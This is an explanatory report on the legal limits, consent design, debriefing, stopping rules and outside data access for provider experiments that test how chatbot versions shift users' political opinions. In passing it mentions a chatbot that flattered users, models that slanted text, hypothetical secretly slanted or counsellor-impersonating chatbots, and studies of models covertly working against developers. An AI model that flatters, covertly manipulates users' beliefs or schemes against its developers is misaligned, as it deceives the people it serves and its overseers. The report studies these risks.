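Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI. To fall under the main ban, a system has to meet all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
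- It thereby causes someone to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The table gives a tentative reading for three experiments.

| Experiment | Banned technique | Distorted decision | Significant harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A puts the road charge's benefits first | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
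| A chatbot secretly argues against its users' political views | Arguable | Unclear | Unclear |
| An AI pretends to be a trauma counsellor | Likely | Depends on what people do as a result | Possible for vulnerable people |

The ban concerns decisions, so a change in belief alone does not violate it. Voting and signing a petition are decisions, but it is unsettled whether changing someone's vote through manipulation counts as significant harm. It is also unclear how the ban applies to an average effect. If version A changes one vote in a thousand, nobody can identify the voter affected or show that her judgement was impaired.

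The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the Act's ban on manipulative AI can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate anyone. That could matter for a chatbot that learned in training to flatter its users, as GPT-4o did in April 2025. But unless the techniques are subliminal, the Act requires them to be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive, and it is debatable whether an unplanned result of training meets that description.

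According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, but not testing in the real world. An A/B test in a deployed chatbot is therefore not exempt. The ban also has no general exception for people who consent, although it would be harder to show that a chatbot had deceived someone who knew what it was trying to do.

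The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) help with interpreting the ban but are not binding. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, complying with the GDPR can help a company show that it also complies with the AI Act. A provider that had obtained explicit consent for its survey would therefore be in a better position under both laws.

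The ban is hardest to apply to small, unintended slants. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* describes tests in which language models rewrote posts on contested topics. The models systematically shifted the posts' positions, for instance in favour of gun control, even when instructed to preserve the meaning. The researchers argue that the AI Act does not directly address this kind of influence. If they are right, a provider could find in an A/B test that one version of its chatbot had shifted thousands of people's opinions and still be free to launch it.

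## Designing consent and limits for experiments on beliefs

A provider that can legally run an experiment without asking users for consent still has to decide whom to ask, what to tell them and when to stop the experiment.

### The case for testing without asking

Providers already change their chatbots for everyone without asking users, and usually without measuring how the change affects users' opinions. If versions A and B are both good enough to launch, a provider can give A to some users and B to others and compare the effects on their opinions, without exposing anyone to a version it wouldn't have been willing to launch.

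An experiment can also change fewer opinions than an untested launch. Suppose version A shifts an evenly split opinion by half a percentage point more than B does. Launching A untested to 100 million users would change a net 500,000 opinions without anyone knowing. An experiment with 1.6 million users on A would change about 8,000, and the provider might decide not to launch A after seeing the result.

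A 2011 article in The American Prospect argues that when researchers work with an organisation such as a police force, a policy the organisation could ethically carry out anyway is still ethical with research added, as long as the research makes it no worse. For example, if the police are using water cannon regardless, it is arguably better to know the effects. The article calls this argument "thoroughly utilitarian".

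Many people nevertheless object more to testing two policies against each other than to launching either one. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety precautions that prevent infections. On a 1-to-5 scale of appropriateness, participants gave average ratings of 3.93 to printing the precautions on every doctor's badge, 4.35 to putting up posters in every treatment room, and 2.74 to randomly assigning patients to one or the other.

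The researchers also analysed participants' comments in four of the experiments. Among people who read about a test, 18 percent complained that nobody had asked or told the patients, compared with fewer than 1 percent of those who read about a single policy for everyone. None of the descriptions mentioned consent. Meyer and colleagues argue that randomly assigning people to A or B takes away no more autonomy than imposing either one on everybody. They accept that people can reasonably want a say before anyone imposes an untested policy on them, but see no reason to demand it only when there is a test.

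### How many people really object to experiments

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argue that much of this result comes from how Meyer and colleagues compared the ratings. Suppose 30 percent of people can't eat dairy and a different 30 percent can't eat peanuts. A dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each unacceptable to 30 percent, but an experiment that might serve either is unacceptable to 60 percent, even if none of them dislikes experiments.

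The fair comparison is therefore between the experiment and whichever policy each person likes less. Meyer's participants had each rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated the rating of the less-liked policy by pairing ratings from different people. In the seven scenarios they reanalysed, the experiments averaged 3.48 and the less-liked policy 3.44, so the aversion to experiments disappeared. They did not reanalyse the hospital scenario, but objected that its description of the test, unlike its descriptions of the policies, shows a director leaving out a precaution that might save lives.

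Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, defended the original finding of experiment aversion. In 2023, Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis ran seven studies and found the aversion only in the one that copied an earlier study exactly, according to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the other six had changed many details at once, and that some measures in those six did show aversion. The effect seems real in some scenarios but sensitive to how researchers describe them.

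People may also vote for an experiment they disapprove of. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans about ways to encourage poor households to replace old refrigerators. Only 39 percent chose an experiment as the most moral option. In another group, whose choices could determine what happened to 200 real households, 72 percent chose the experiment, as did 67 percent of 75 policy experts. However, participants could earn money by later predicting the results, and they were choosing for other people.

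For a provider, the more relevant question is whether people would accept being assigned to an experiment themselves. *Subjects and Scholars' Views on the Ethics of Political Science Field Experiments* (Desposato, 2018) found that in some cases half of respondents would rather not be in a typical field experiment without their consent. Both the public and scholars reacted worst when the purpose was morally ambiguous, and a company's experiment on political opinions could easily fit that description.

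### Why beliefs are a harder case

When a hospital poster tries to change what doctors do, they can read it and disagree. Someone who asks a chatbot about a road charge is usually trying to form her own opinion. If the order of the paragraphs in the answer changes that opinion, she can't weigh or resist the influence because she doesn't know about it. In experiments with slanted autocomplete suggestions, most people did not notice the slant, and warnings did not help.

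Meyer and colleagues could reply that a launch influences a user in the same way as a secret test. But everyone sees a launch, so users can compare experiences and complain, as they did within days of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. A user in a secret test may be the only person she knows with that version. Users don't consent to launches either, but that may be a reason to oversee launches more closely rather than to leave tests alone.

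Ethics boards are poorly placed to assess effects on a whole electorate. *Protecting the Community*, which draws lessons from an election experiment in Montana, explains that boards protect individual participants and generally exclude questions about people in the aggregate. Whitfield (2019), in *Toward a Separate Ethics of Political Field Experiments*, adds that experiments may also harm political norms and institutions. Rose McDermott and Peter Hatemi have proposed a principle of "respect for wider communities" to protect people outside a study (described in Brown University's *Ethics in Field Experimentation*, 2020). The principle would cover, for example, a resident who never uses a chatbot but has to pay a road charge that passed by a few hundred votes.

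The provider also learns how to persuade people. An experiment that varies one feature at a time explains an effect most clearly, which also makes its result the easiest to reuse. A company that finds that putting benefits first raises support by half a point could use that method for an advertiser, a government or its own lobbying. Comparing two whole updates reveals less about how to persuade people.

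The same research can show how to limit persuasion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate information cut its ability to promote the theories by about two thirds, but it remained about as good at arguing against them. A provider could limit misuse by withholding the results from its advertising and policy teams, and by promising never to train a model to move opinions in a chosen direction.

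### Three experiments compared

Suppose the provider is considering three experiments on the road charge.

The first compares versions A and B, both candidates for the next update. The argument for testing without individual consent is strongest here, provided the company really would launch either version. A company could claim this about almost any version, so it should record the decision before the test and put both versions through its usual safety checks. It should also be unsure which version is better for users, a condition called equipoise. *A call for structured ethics appendices in social science papers* (Asiedu, Karlan and colleagues, 2021) recommends that researchers explain equipoise in print, along with possible harms to nonparticipants and conflicts of interest.

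In another experiment, the provider makes the chatbot less agreeable, hoping that it will influence users less. This version could still cause harm. A user in distress might feel rejected and switch to a more flattering chatbot, and a chatbot that challenges people's opinions might change those opinions more than one that agrees. If the provider has good evidence that the agreeable version harms people, keeping half of users on it for a clean comparison is hard to defend. Without such evidence, the provider could run the experiment much like an ordinary launch test, but with closer monitoring and an easy way to switch back.

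In the last experiment, the provider deliberately slants its answers against the road charge to see how far opinions move. The provider would never launch this version, so it can't argue that users would have received it anyway. The research alone creates the risk to them. The provider should therefore run this experiment only with adults who have agreed to talk to a chatbot that may try to influence them, preferably outside the product.

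The experiments differ in whether the provider would defend giving every version to everyone, and in whether it made the versions different in order to change opinions. Dietvorst and colleagues think people object to an experiment when they object to a policy it tests. A secretly slanted chatbot is objectionable whether or not users are randomly assigned to it, so the dispute over experiment aversion matters mostly for the test of two candidate updates.

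### What each kind of consent costs the measurement

| Consent design | What users know before the test | Main cost to the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in panel | They may get different versions, and the study is about opinions | Volunteers may differ from other users and look out for a slant |
| General consent, with disclosure later | They may be in a study of opinions at some point in the next year | Volunteers may differ, and some may withdraw their data afterwards |
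| Consent to a survey only | A pollster will link their answers to their account | Few people answer |
| Notice with a right to opt out | Whatever the notice explains, if they read it | The notice may change how people read the answers |

An opt-in panel gives users the most control, and it may lose fewer answers than providers fear. Most people ignore surveys, so the provider needs volunteers even if it assigns versions in secret. Detecting an effect of 0.01 standard deviations (SD) would require 1.6 million invitations per arm without an opt-in requirement. If half of those willing to answer the surveys refused to join the experiment, the provider would have to invite 3.2 million per arm. A company with hundreds of millions of users could do that, though it would be expensive. An opt-in panel loses more participants when the outcome is a voting record, because the provider could otherwise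 have included people who never answer surveys.

The harder problem is that volunteers may not respond like everyone else. Someone who joins a study of AI and opinions may trust the chatbot more than most people do, or read its answers more suspiciously.

General consent in advance reduces suspicion because participants don't know when an experiment is running or what it concerns. The provider could ask once a year, describe the kinds of study it might run, and explain each study when it ends. A fair design should probably then let people delete their data, but the study can lose the people whose opinions changed most. Suppose 1,000 users of version A average 52 points of support and 1,000 users of version B average 50. If 40 angry users of A, averaging 77, withdraw after learning which version they had, A's average falls to about 51, and about half of the measured effect disappears. The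 provider should report how many people withdrew from each arm. Asking about deletion before telling people their arm would reduce the bias, but they would decide with less information.

A provider that asks only for consent to a survey can keep the hypothesis hidden, but respondents who agree to answer questions haven't agreed to receive a different chatbot. Survey consent is therefore suitable for comparing two versions that the provider would launch anyway, but it is a poor basis for testing a deliberately slanted chatbot.

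When users are notified and can opt out, few do, so the sample stays close to the whole population. But not opting out is weak evidence of agreement. If half of users would rather not take part and only 2 percent opt out, most of the rest of that half probably didn't read the notice. The provider should process opt-outs before assigning anyone, so that they can't differ between the arms.

For an ordinary launch test, a reasonable compromise is to notify all users, let them opt out of assignment, and ask separately for explicit consent to the survey. If a change poses a foreseeable risk to users, the test should use an opt-in panel or general consent.

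### Whether debriefing can undo a belief effect

Debriefing means telling participants afterwards what an experiment did and why. In Google DeepMind's trial of personalised chatbots, Akbulut and colleagues debriefed even people who had dropped out, told them which condition they had been in, and let them ask to have their data permanently removed. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* recommends debriefing for potentially deceptive tests when telling participants beforehand would distort the results.

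There is some evidence that a debriefing can also reverse a change in belief. In their first experiment, Costello and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards argue for a conspiracy theory, and participants' belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points on a 0-to-100 scale. The researchers then told participants that the AI had misled them, and an AI rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. With the ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4.

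These participants answered immediately after the correction, so the experiment doesn't show how long the reversal lasted. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) had a chatbot argue against theories about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. One to two months later, belief in conspiracy theories was still lower in some analyses but not in others.

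The correction also moved people past their starting point. This may be welcome when the belief is a false conspiracy theory, but the road charge has no correct level of support. If version A raised a user's support by two points and the debriefing lowered it by three, the provider would have influenced that user twice and left their support one point below where it started.

Slanted answers made up of true statements are harder to correct because there are no false claims to rebut. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, apparently by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context. In the debriefing, a provider could show version A's users what version B would have answered, but evidence on whether this works is hard to find. The provider could test this by surveying one random group just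 before the debriefing and another a month after it, without delaying anyone's debriefing.

Debriefing can't undo a vote a user has cast or change what she has told other people, so the provider can't rely on it to make a risky experiment acceptable.

### Limits on who takes part, when and for how long

The provider should exclude minors and anyone whose recent conversations suggest a crisis. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users. If that rate is typical, an experiment on 3.2 million people would otherwise include about 2,200 such users. The provider should base these exclusions on data from before assignment. If someone shows signs of crisis later, the provider should move her to whichever version is safest but still count her in her original arm. Because of these exclusions, the experiment can't measure effects on some of the people most at risk, which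 is a real loss but better than experimenting on them.

Experiments on contested political topics should also stop well before a vote. If an effect shrinks by a tenth each week, about 12 percent of it remains after 20 weeks. The provider could exclude only users in places with an upcoming vote, or keep the topic out of the experiment there, since some electorate is always about to vote and a worldwide ban would leave no time for experiments. During the same period, the provider should avoid launching untested versions in those places, because a launch could influence more voters than the experiment would have.

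The American Political Science Association (APSA) has also asked whether research that could affect elections or attitudes should use only the minimum statistical power it needs. Such studies are hard to keep small when effects are small, because detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many participants and so changes twice as many opinions in total.

The provider can change far fewer opinions by assigning only people who have already joined a survey panel. If three quarters of them answer the final survey, the provider needs about 105,000 people on version A, and an effect of half a percentage point changes about 530 opinions instead of 8,000. The provider can also cap the share of any one electorate on a given version. If 1 percent of a city's voters are on A, the same effect would move the result by 0.005 percentage points, plus any influence those users have on other voters.

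A stopping rule specifies in advance which results would end the experiment early. Checking repeatedly for a difference raises the risk of a false alarm. With ten evenly spaced checks at the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 percent. Lowering the threshold to about 1 percent at each check brings that chance back to 5 percent. For dangerous outcomes, such as more messages about self-harm in one arm, the provider should use a looser threshold and accept more false alarms.

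A stopping rule is harder to write for opinions, because a rise in support for the road charge isn't a harm in itself. The provider could stop the experiment if support differs between the arms by more than two percentage points in either direction, or if users of one version become clearly worse informed. The provider may not know which version caused the gap, so the safest response is usually to return everyone to the version they had before the experiment.

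A short pilot can catch problems before any stopping rule is needed. Akbulut and colleagues ran a two-day pilot with 119 people and noticed the model escalating the emotional content of some conversations. They changed its instructions in every condition before starting the main study.

The people who decide whether to stop an experiment shouldn't gain from continuing it. Drug trials often use an independent monitoring board that sees the results for each arm while the sponsor does not. A chatbot provider could set up a similar board with the power to end the experiment and to check who uses the findings afterwards. An internal ethics committee, such as the one that approved the DeepMind trial, is less independent because its members may work for the company.

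The provider's published plan should cover the questions, analysis, exclusions and stopping rules. If publishing it beforehand would reveal the hypothesis to participants, the provider can file a dated copy with an outside registry and release it when the experiment ends. *Implementing New Norms for Research with Human Participants* summarises APSA's principles, under which researchers should explain whom they asked for consent and why, justify any deception, and report likely effects on political processes.

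### Fairness to people without the chatbot

A holdout group raises a different problem because its members lose access to something useful. Undergraduates with access to AI learned more in Contractor and Reyes's experiment, so withholding a chatbot before exams could lower a student's marks. The loss isn't always clear, though. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely.

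Random assignment gives everyone the same chance of being held out, but it still treats equal people differently. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* describes trials in Kenya and South Africa in which some people in the control groups thought the random division was unfair. Such resentment can also distort the results if it affects the holdout group's opinion of the road charge.

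Delaying access to a new feature is easier to justify than taking away one that people depend on, especially if the provider can't serve everybody at once and would otherwise choose whom to serve first. To withhold an existing product, the provider should ask for volunteers and pay them, as the abstention experiments did. It should also exempt people who use the chatbot for work or because of a disability, and let anyone return early and still be paid for the time they completed.

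The provider can also hold out fewer people by surveying more of those who keep access. For an effect of 0.01 SD, surveying nine people with access for each person held out cuts the answers needed from the holdout group from 157,000 to about 87,000. The provider then needs about 785,000 answers from people with access, but they give up only the time to answer the survey.

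## Independent researchers' access to experiment data

If OpenAI announced that versions A and B had the same effect on users' opinions of the road charge, a reader couldn't tell whether the random assignment had worked, which users the company had left out of the analysis, or how many other tests it had run. An outsider would need seven records to check the result.

| Record | What an outsider can check with it |
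|---|---|
| Assignment log | Whether the arms have the planned sizes and contained similar people at the start |
| Exposure records | Whether users got their assigned version, and whether either version changed during the test |
| Description of the variants | What differed between the versions |
| Survey outcomes | Whether the reported effect follows from the answers, and how many invited users answered in each arm |
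| Exclusions | Whether the provider removed people because of something that happened after assignment |
| Protocol | Whether the provider chose its questions and analysis before seeing the results |
| List of unpublished tests | Whether the published test is typical |

A written description of the variants may not help independent researchers much, because nobody can tell from a list of training changes how a model will answer questions about a policy such as a road charge. Working copies of both versions are more useful, since researchers can ask each the same questions.

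If a provider releases only averages, they can hide an effect from outside researchers. Suppose version A raises everyone's support by two points on a 100-point scale. In each arm, 1,000 people answer the final survey. Half are supporters, who would otherwise average 70, and half are opponents, who would otherwise average 30. The provider then excludes 200 people from each arm because they hardly used the chatbot in the last week. In B's arm these are 100 supporters and 100 opponents, but in A's arm they are 140 supporters and 60 opponents. The remaining 800 people in each arm average 50, so the provider reports no effect. An outsider who also had the excluded people's answers would find averages of 52 for A and 50 for B.

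### Checking the data without exposing conversations

Most of these checks don't require access to users' conversations. Researchers can recalculate the effect from coded identifiers, assigned arms, dates and survey answers. They need the conversations only to find out how often each version discussed the charge and what it said, and they can run a classifier on the conversations without taking a copy.

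Providers can let independent researchers analyze experiment data in a secure data room. Researchers log in to computers run by the provider or a third party, and take away only tables that staff have checked for anything that could identify a user. Providers can also run researchers' code for them. The provider gives researchers an invented dataset with the same columns as the real one, they write their analysis on it, and the provider runs the code on the real records and returns the results. This exposes less user data, but researchers can't look through the real records for oddities, and they have to trust that the provider used the complete data.

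The provider can reduce the need for trust by publishing a hash of the assignment log when the experiment starts. If it later removes a user or moves her to the other arm, the log's hash will change, and an auditor with access to the log can detect this. An outside pollster could keep the survey answers, since a hash can't show that they are genuine.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

Companies usually decide for themselves whether to share experiment data. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, note that only AI companies hold the logs of users' interactions with their models, and that academic partnerships typically require the company's approval to publish.

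The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal route to data from very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). OpenAI has four months from notification to comply, until January 2027.

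It is unclear whether the designation covers all of ChatGPT. In its press release, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission designates "ChatGPT" without limiting this to search, calls the product a "hybrid service", and says it can investigate "any related system" where applicable. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, but they compare it to the designation of Snapchat, which covered its social network and not its messaging. They think the chat function may count as a related system whose risks OpenAI has to assess. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the designation as covering only the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information, not the conversational part.

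Lawyers had already proposed different ways of fitting ChatGPT into the act. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) classifies ChatGPT's search function as a hosting service when separated from the other features. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) instead describes products like ChatGPT as hybrid hosting services that combine search, text generation and user interaction.

The scope of the designation affects what data researchers could obtain from an A/B test. If ChatGPT consults the council's website before answering a question about the road charge, the answer clearly involves search. If it answers from what it learned in training, OpenAI could argue that the data fall outside the designation. A test of a new model would contain both kinds of answer. Sharing only the conversations that involved a search would invalidate the randomized comparison if one version searched more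 often than the other.

### How a researcher applies

Article 40(4) of the DSA, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces, gives "vetted researchers" access to data that are not public. The detailed procedure is in a delegated act, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025). For ChatGPT, it works like this:

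1. Researchers apply through an online portal, either to the regulator in their own organisation's country or directly to Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The Irish regulator makes the final decision in both cases, because OpenAI's service is established in Ireland.
2. The regulator checks that the researchers belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, have disclosed their funding and can protect the data. They must also show that they need the data for a permitted purpose, and promise to publish their results free of charge.
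3. Within 80 working days, the regulator either sends OpenAI a "reasoned request" for the data or tells the researchers why it won't. It can take longer if it gives reasons.
4. OpenAI has 15 days to ask for changes to the request. It can do so only if it doesn't have access to the data, or if sharing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It has to propose an alternative.
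5. The regulator decides within another 15 days. If OpenAI still disagrees, it can ask for mediation, which the regulator is free to decline.

If every step, including mediation, took the longest time allowed, the researchers would wait about 33 weeks, and longer if the regulator extended its deadline or OpenAI went to court. Under the delegated act, commercial considerations are not automatic grounds for refusal, though they can justify stricter conditions, such as a secure data room. The act also requires a data room to have enough computing power for the research and prohibits providers from restricting standard analytical tools unless the request specifies the restriction.

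The conditions set no location requirement for the research organisation, and the delegated act provides for transfers of personal data outside the EU. The limit on purpose is tighter, because researchers have to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures a provider takes against them. These risks include negative effects on elections, so a study of whether ChatGPT could influence a referendum on the road charge should qualify. A test on only American users is harder to justify unless the researchers can show that it reveals something about a risk in the EU.

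### Whether A/B tests are included

The delegated act mentions A/B tests only in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles. The recital's examples of data that researchers can request include data on testing new features before deployment, "including the results of A/B tests".

Researchers have a good argument for requesting individual assignment and exposure records if they can show that they need them. OpenAI could argue that "results" means averages, or that a changed persona is not a new feature, but the same list includes individual users' histories of what they saw and did, and its items are only examples, so other kinds of data can qualify. The binding articles also require providers to supply whatever researchers need to understand the data, such as codebooks and changelogs.

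Tech Policy Press describes a "data standoff" in which researchers must specify the data they want, even though this may be hard to do in advance. The delegated act requires providers to publish catalogues of their data, but the catalogues don't have to be complete. An outsider may therefore never learn whether OpenAI has tested how two versions of its chatbot affect users' opinions.

Article 40 covers access to data and doesn't let researchers make a provider run an experiment. The delegated act accepts that a provider may be unable to supply data because they don't exist. If OpenAI has never asked users about the road charge, researchers can't obtain their answers. According to Slaughter and May (2026), OpenAI must assess the systemic risks of its service every year and before it introduces functions likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The Commission might decide that an assessment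 that doesn't measure effects on beliefs is inadequate, but it isn't clear that it could demand a randomized experiment.

Researchers could partly get around this by measuring beliefs themselves. They could survey a panel of ChatGPT users every month, with permission to link answers to accounts, and later ask OpenAI which arm each user had been in during any A/B test. OpenAI couldn't treat the panel differently during the test because it wouldn't know who was in it. The main difficulty is sample size. If a test covered 1 percent of users, a panel of 5,000 people would contain about 25 in each arm, enough to detect only effects of about 0.8 SD or larger. A test that split all users evenly between two arms would put about 2,500 panel members in each, enough to detect effects as small as about 0.08 SD.

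### Access so far

Experience with other services suggests that access will be slow at first. One research team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) reports that the Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed on five of seven points. Among other things, the researchers hadn't given enough evidence that they were independent of commercial interests or that they would keep the data secure.

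In May 2026, regulators met with the large platforms to help launch the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The law firm Matheson said the process was at "a very early stage" and was still expecting the Irish regulator to start issuing requests. Vermeulen and Lemoine reported that by September the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch was using vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks away from news sites. OpenAI's duties begin only after its four-month period ends, so researchers still couldn't use Article 40 to demand ChatGPT data in December 2026.

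A separate rule, Article 40(12), gives researchers access to public data without vetting by a regulator. The Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including failure to provide such data, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On*. But chatbot conversations are normally private, so this rule is of little use for studying what ChatGPT tells people about a road charge.

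### Experiments with the company's permission

Researchers who want to run a new experiment, not just get data from an old one, can do so with or without a provider's cooperation. The table shows what they can randomize in each case.

| Arrangement | What researchers can randomize | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership with a large provider | Any part of the product that the provider agrees to change | Anything it refuses to change |
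| Work with a smaller provider | The model, system prompt or persona that its users get | Versions of the most widely used chatbots |
| Browser extension | What volunteers see on their computers | The underlying model, or anything in a phone app |
| Donated chats | Nothing in the chats themselves, which have already taken place | The version each donor used |
| Researchers' own chat interface | The model, instructions and memory that volunteers get | The product that people already use |

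Meta's project on the 2020 US election is the main example of a partnership that measured beliefs. It changed some users' feeds and paid others to leave the platforms. The outside academics took no money from Meta, and Meta says in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that they had full operational and intellectual independence. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, followed the work as an independent observer. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, he and several of the researchers say Meta provided virtually all the data they requested and didn't try to influence the research.

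Wagner nevertheless concluded that the project should not be a model for others. In a Science article, he called the studies rigorous, transparent and trustworthy, but said they had "independence by permission". Meta had agreed to this project but could decline the next one. No similar partnership studied the 2024 election, a gap criticized in a Tech Policy Press commentary on Meta's emergency election measures. By then, Meta had also made its platforms harder for academics to study.

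According to Times Higher Education, academics in the project replied that it showed the huge value of opening such data to research, though those involved also warned against repeating the arrangement. The experiments can be sound even if Meta had too much control over whether they happened. Wagner's criticism mainly concerns experiments that a company never permits.

Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, wrote that the results added to research showing little evidence that key features of the platforms alone cause harmful polarization. Some of the academics disagreed with the company's account, according to another Tech Policy Press commentary. Other researchers could test such claims if they had access to the individual records. A public, dated log of changes to Facebook's feed would also have made it easier to settle the later dispute over its emergency measures.

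In OpenAI's trial with MIT, the researchers randomized volunteers' voice modes and conversation topics, but not the version of ChatGPT that ordinary users received.

OpenAI has since agreed to give outsiders deeper access for other purposes. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get access to internal resources that can include model checkpoints, source code and training data. They will study, among other things, whether models covertly work against their developers. None of the assessments ITPro describes concerns users' beliefs, but the agreements show that a provider can let outsiders examine confidential systems when it wants to or comes under political pressure.

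A smaller provider may be more willing to change its product for researchers. Agnes AI, for example, let academics compare two personas among new users who came to the chatbot for their own reasons. But a small company's users may differ from ChatGPT's, and it can still stop the experiment or refuse to share the data.

### Experiments without permission

Researchers can use a browser extension to change what people see without the company's help. Agarwal and Sen used one to hide Google's AI summaries from a random group of volunteers, and other researchers have used extensions to reorder feeds on X as the posts load. An extension for a chatbot could hide the last paragraph of an answer or move the cost of the road charge to the top.

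When the extension changes an answer, the chatbot's record of the conversation still contains the original, so if the user asks about "your first point", the model may discuss a different point from the one the user means. Feeds don't have this problem. The extension also can't change answers in the phone app, and the company can break it by redesigning the website.

Researchers can instead pay people to use settings a product offers, as Gauthier and colleagues did with the two feeds on X. For example, researchers could randomly assign ChatGPT users to turn memory off or leave it on for two months. This changes the real product on every device, but only in ways the provider allows.

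Researchers can study donated chats, which are conversation histories that people download and give to them. These histories show what a deployed chatbot told its users, which is hard to learn any other way. However, donors choose their own questions and may leave out embarrassing conversations. They also usually don't know whether they were in an A/B test. European users could ask OpenAI under the GDPR, which gives people a right to see their own data, but it is uncertain whether the company would include which arm of a test they were in.

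Researchers have the most control when they build their own chat interface. *Cloze* (Flathers, Cipriani and Torous, 2026) describes an open-source platform for mental health studies that connects to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or to open models on a university's own computers. The platform can randomly assign participants to models and system prompts, and it records the model version, instructions and timing for each message. It looks like an ordinary chatbot so that participants don't react to an unfamiliar design.

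Such records would improve on much existing research. Flathers and colleagues cite a review of generative AI in mental health care in which only 57 percent of studies documented even basic settings. They also mention two more general tools, Simple Chat, which adds language models to survey software, and CLPC, which lets participants switch models mid-conversation.

Cloze puts safety instructions that researchers can't remove before their own, so a study can't test how a model behaves without those safety instructions. More generally, Strauss and colleagues point out that models reached through a company's programming interface may lack the guardrails and other additions of its consumer app. Even if two arms are comparable in the researchers' interface, the difference between them may be larger or smaller than it would be between the same two models in ChatGPT. Participants may also keep asking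 their usual chatbot about the road charge, which would weaken the contrast between the arms.

These methods let researchers choose their own questions and publish without a provider's approval. But researchers have to recruit and usually pay every participant, so their studies are unlikely to reach the 157,000 answers per arm needed to detect an effect of 0.01 SD when the analysis doesn't adjust for participants' earlier opinions.

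### Unpublished tests and registries

Even complete data from one experiment don't show what happened in the others. Suppose a provider tests 20 updates with 157,000 answers per arm, and each update shifts support for the road charge by 0.01 SD. About 16 of the tests will show a significant effect. If the provider publishes only the other four, readers will see only nonsignificant results from very large experiments, with estimates averaging about 0.005 SD, half the real effect. An outsider who checks those four experiments will find nothing wrong with them.

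Strauss and colleagues argue that commercial incentives may discourage AI companies from publishing findings that could hurt sales or invite regulation. They examined generative AI research from five companies and six American universities up to March 2025 and found that only 4 percent of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes areas of deployment such as persuasion, misinformation and medical use. The universities' share was only slightly higher, at 6 percent, so a lack of data or interest may explain much of why such papers are scarce. A count of published papers can't show how many results companies withheld.

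If a provider files its plan in a registry before every experiment, with a deadline for publishing the results, anyone can see when the deadline has passed without a result. The registry could keep the plan secret until the experiment ends but show immediately that the entry exists.

Article 40 creates part of such a record. Regulators must publish an overview of every reasoned request, including the research topic, the provider and the data requested, so readers can notice if a vetted study is never published. The overviews don't list the tests that providers run for themselves. A public list of those tests would also help researchers name the data they want when they apply.

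Providers run so many tests of buttons and prices that a full registry entry for each would be impractical. They could register every test that changes what the model says or asks users about their beliefs, and report only the number of other tests. An auditor could check for missing entries by comparing the registry with the software that assigns accounts to test groups. If the software hashes each account together with a different name for every experiment, it already needs a list of those names. The auditor could look for names with no registry entry and ask for a sample of the tests the provider classed as routine.
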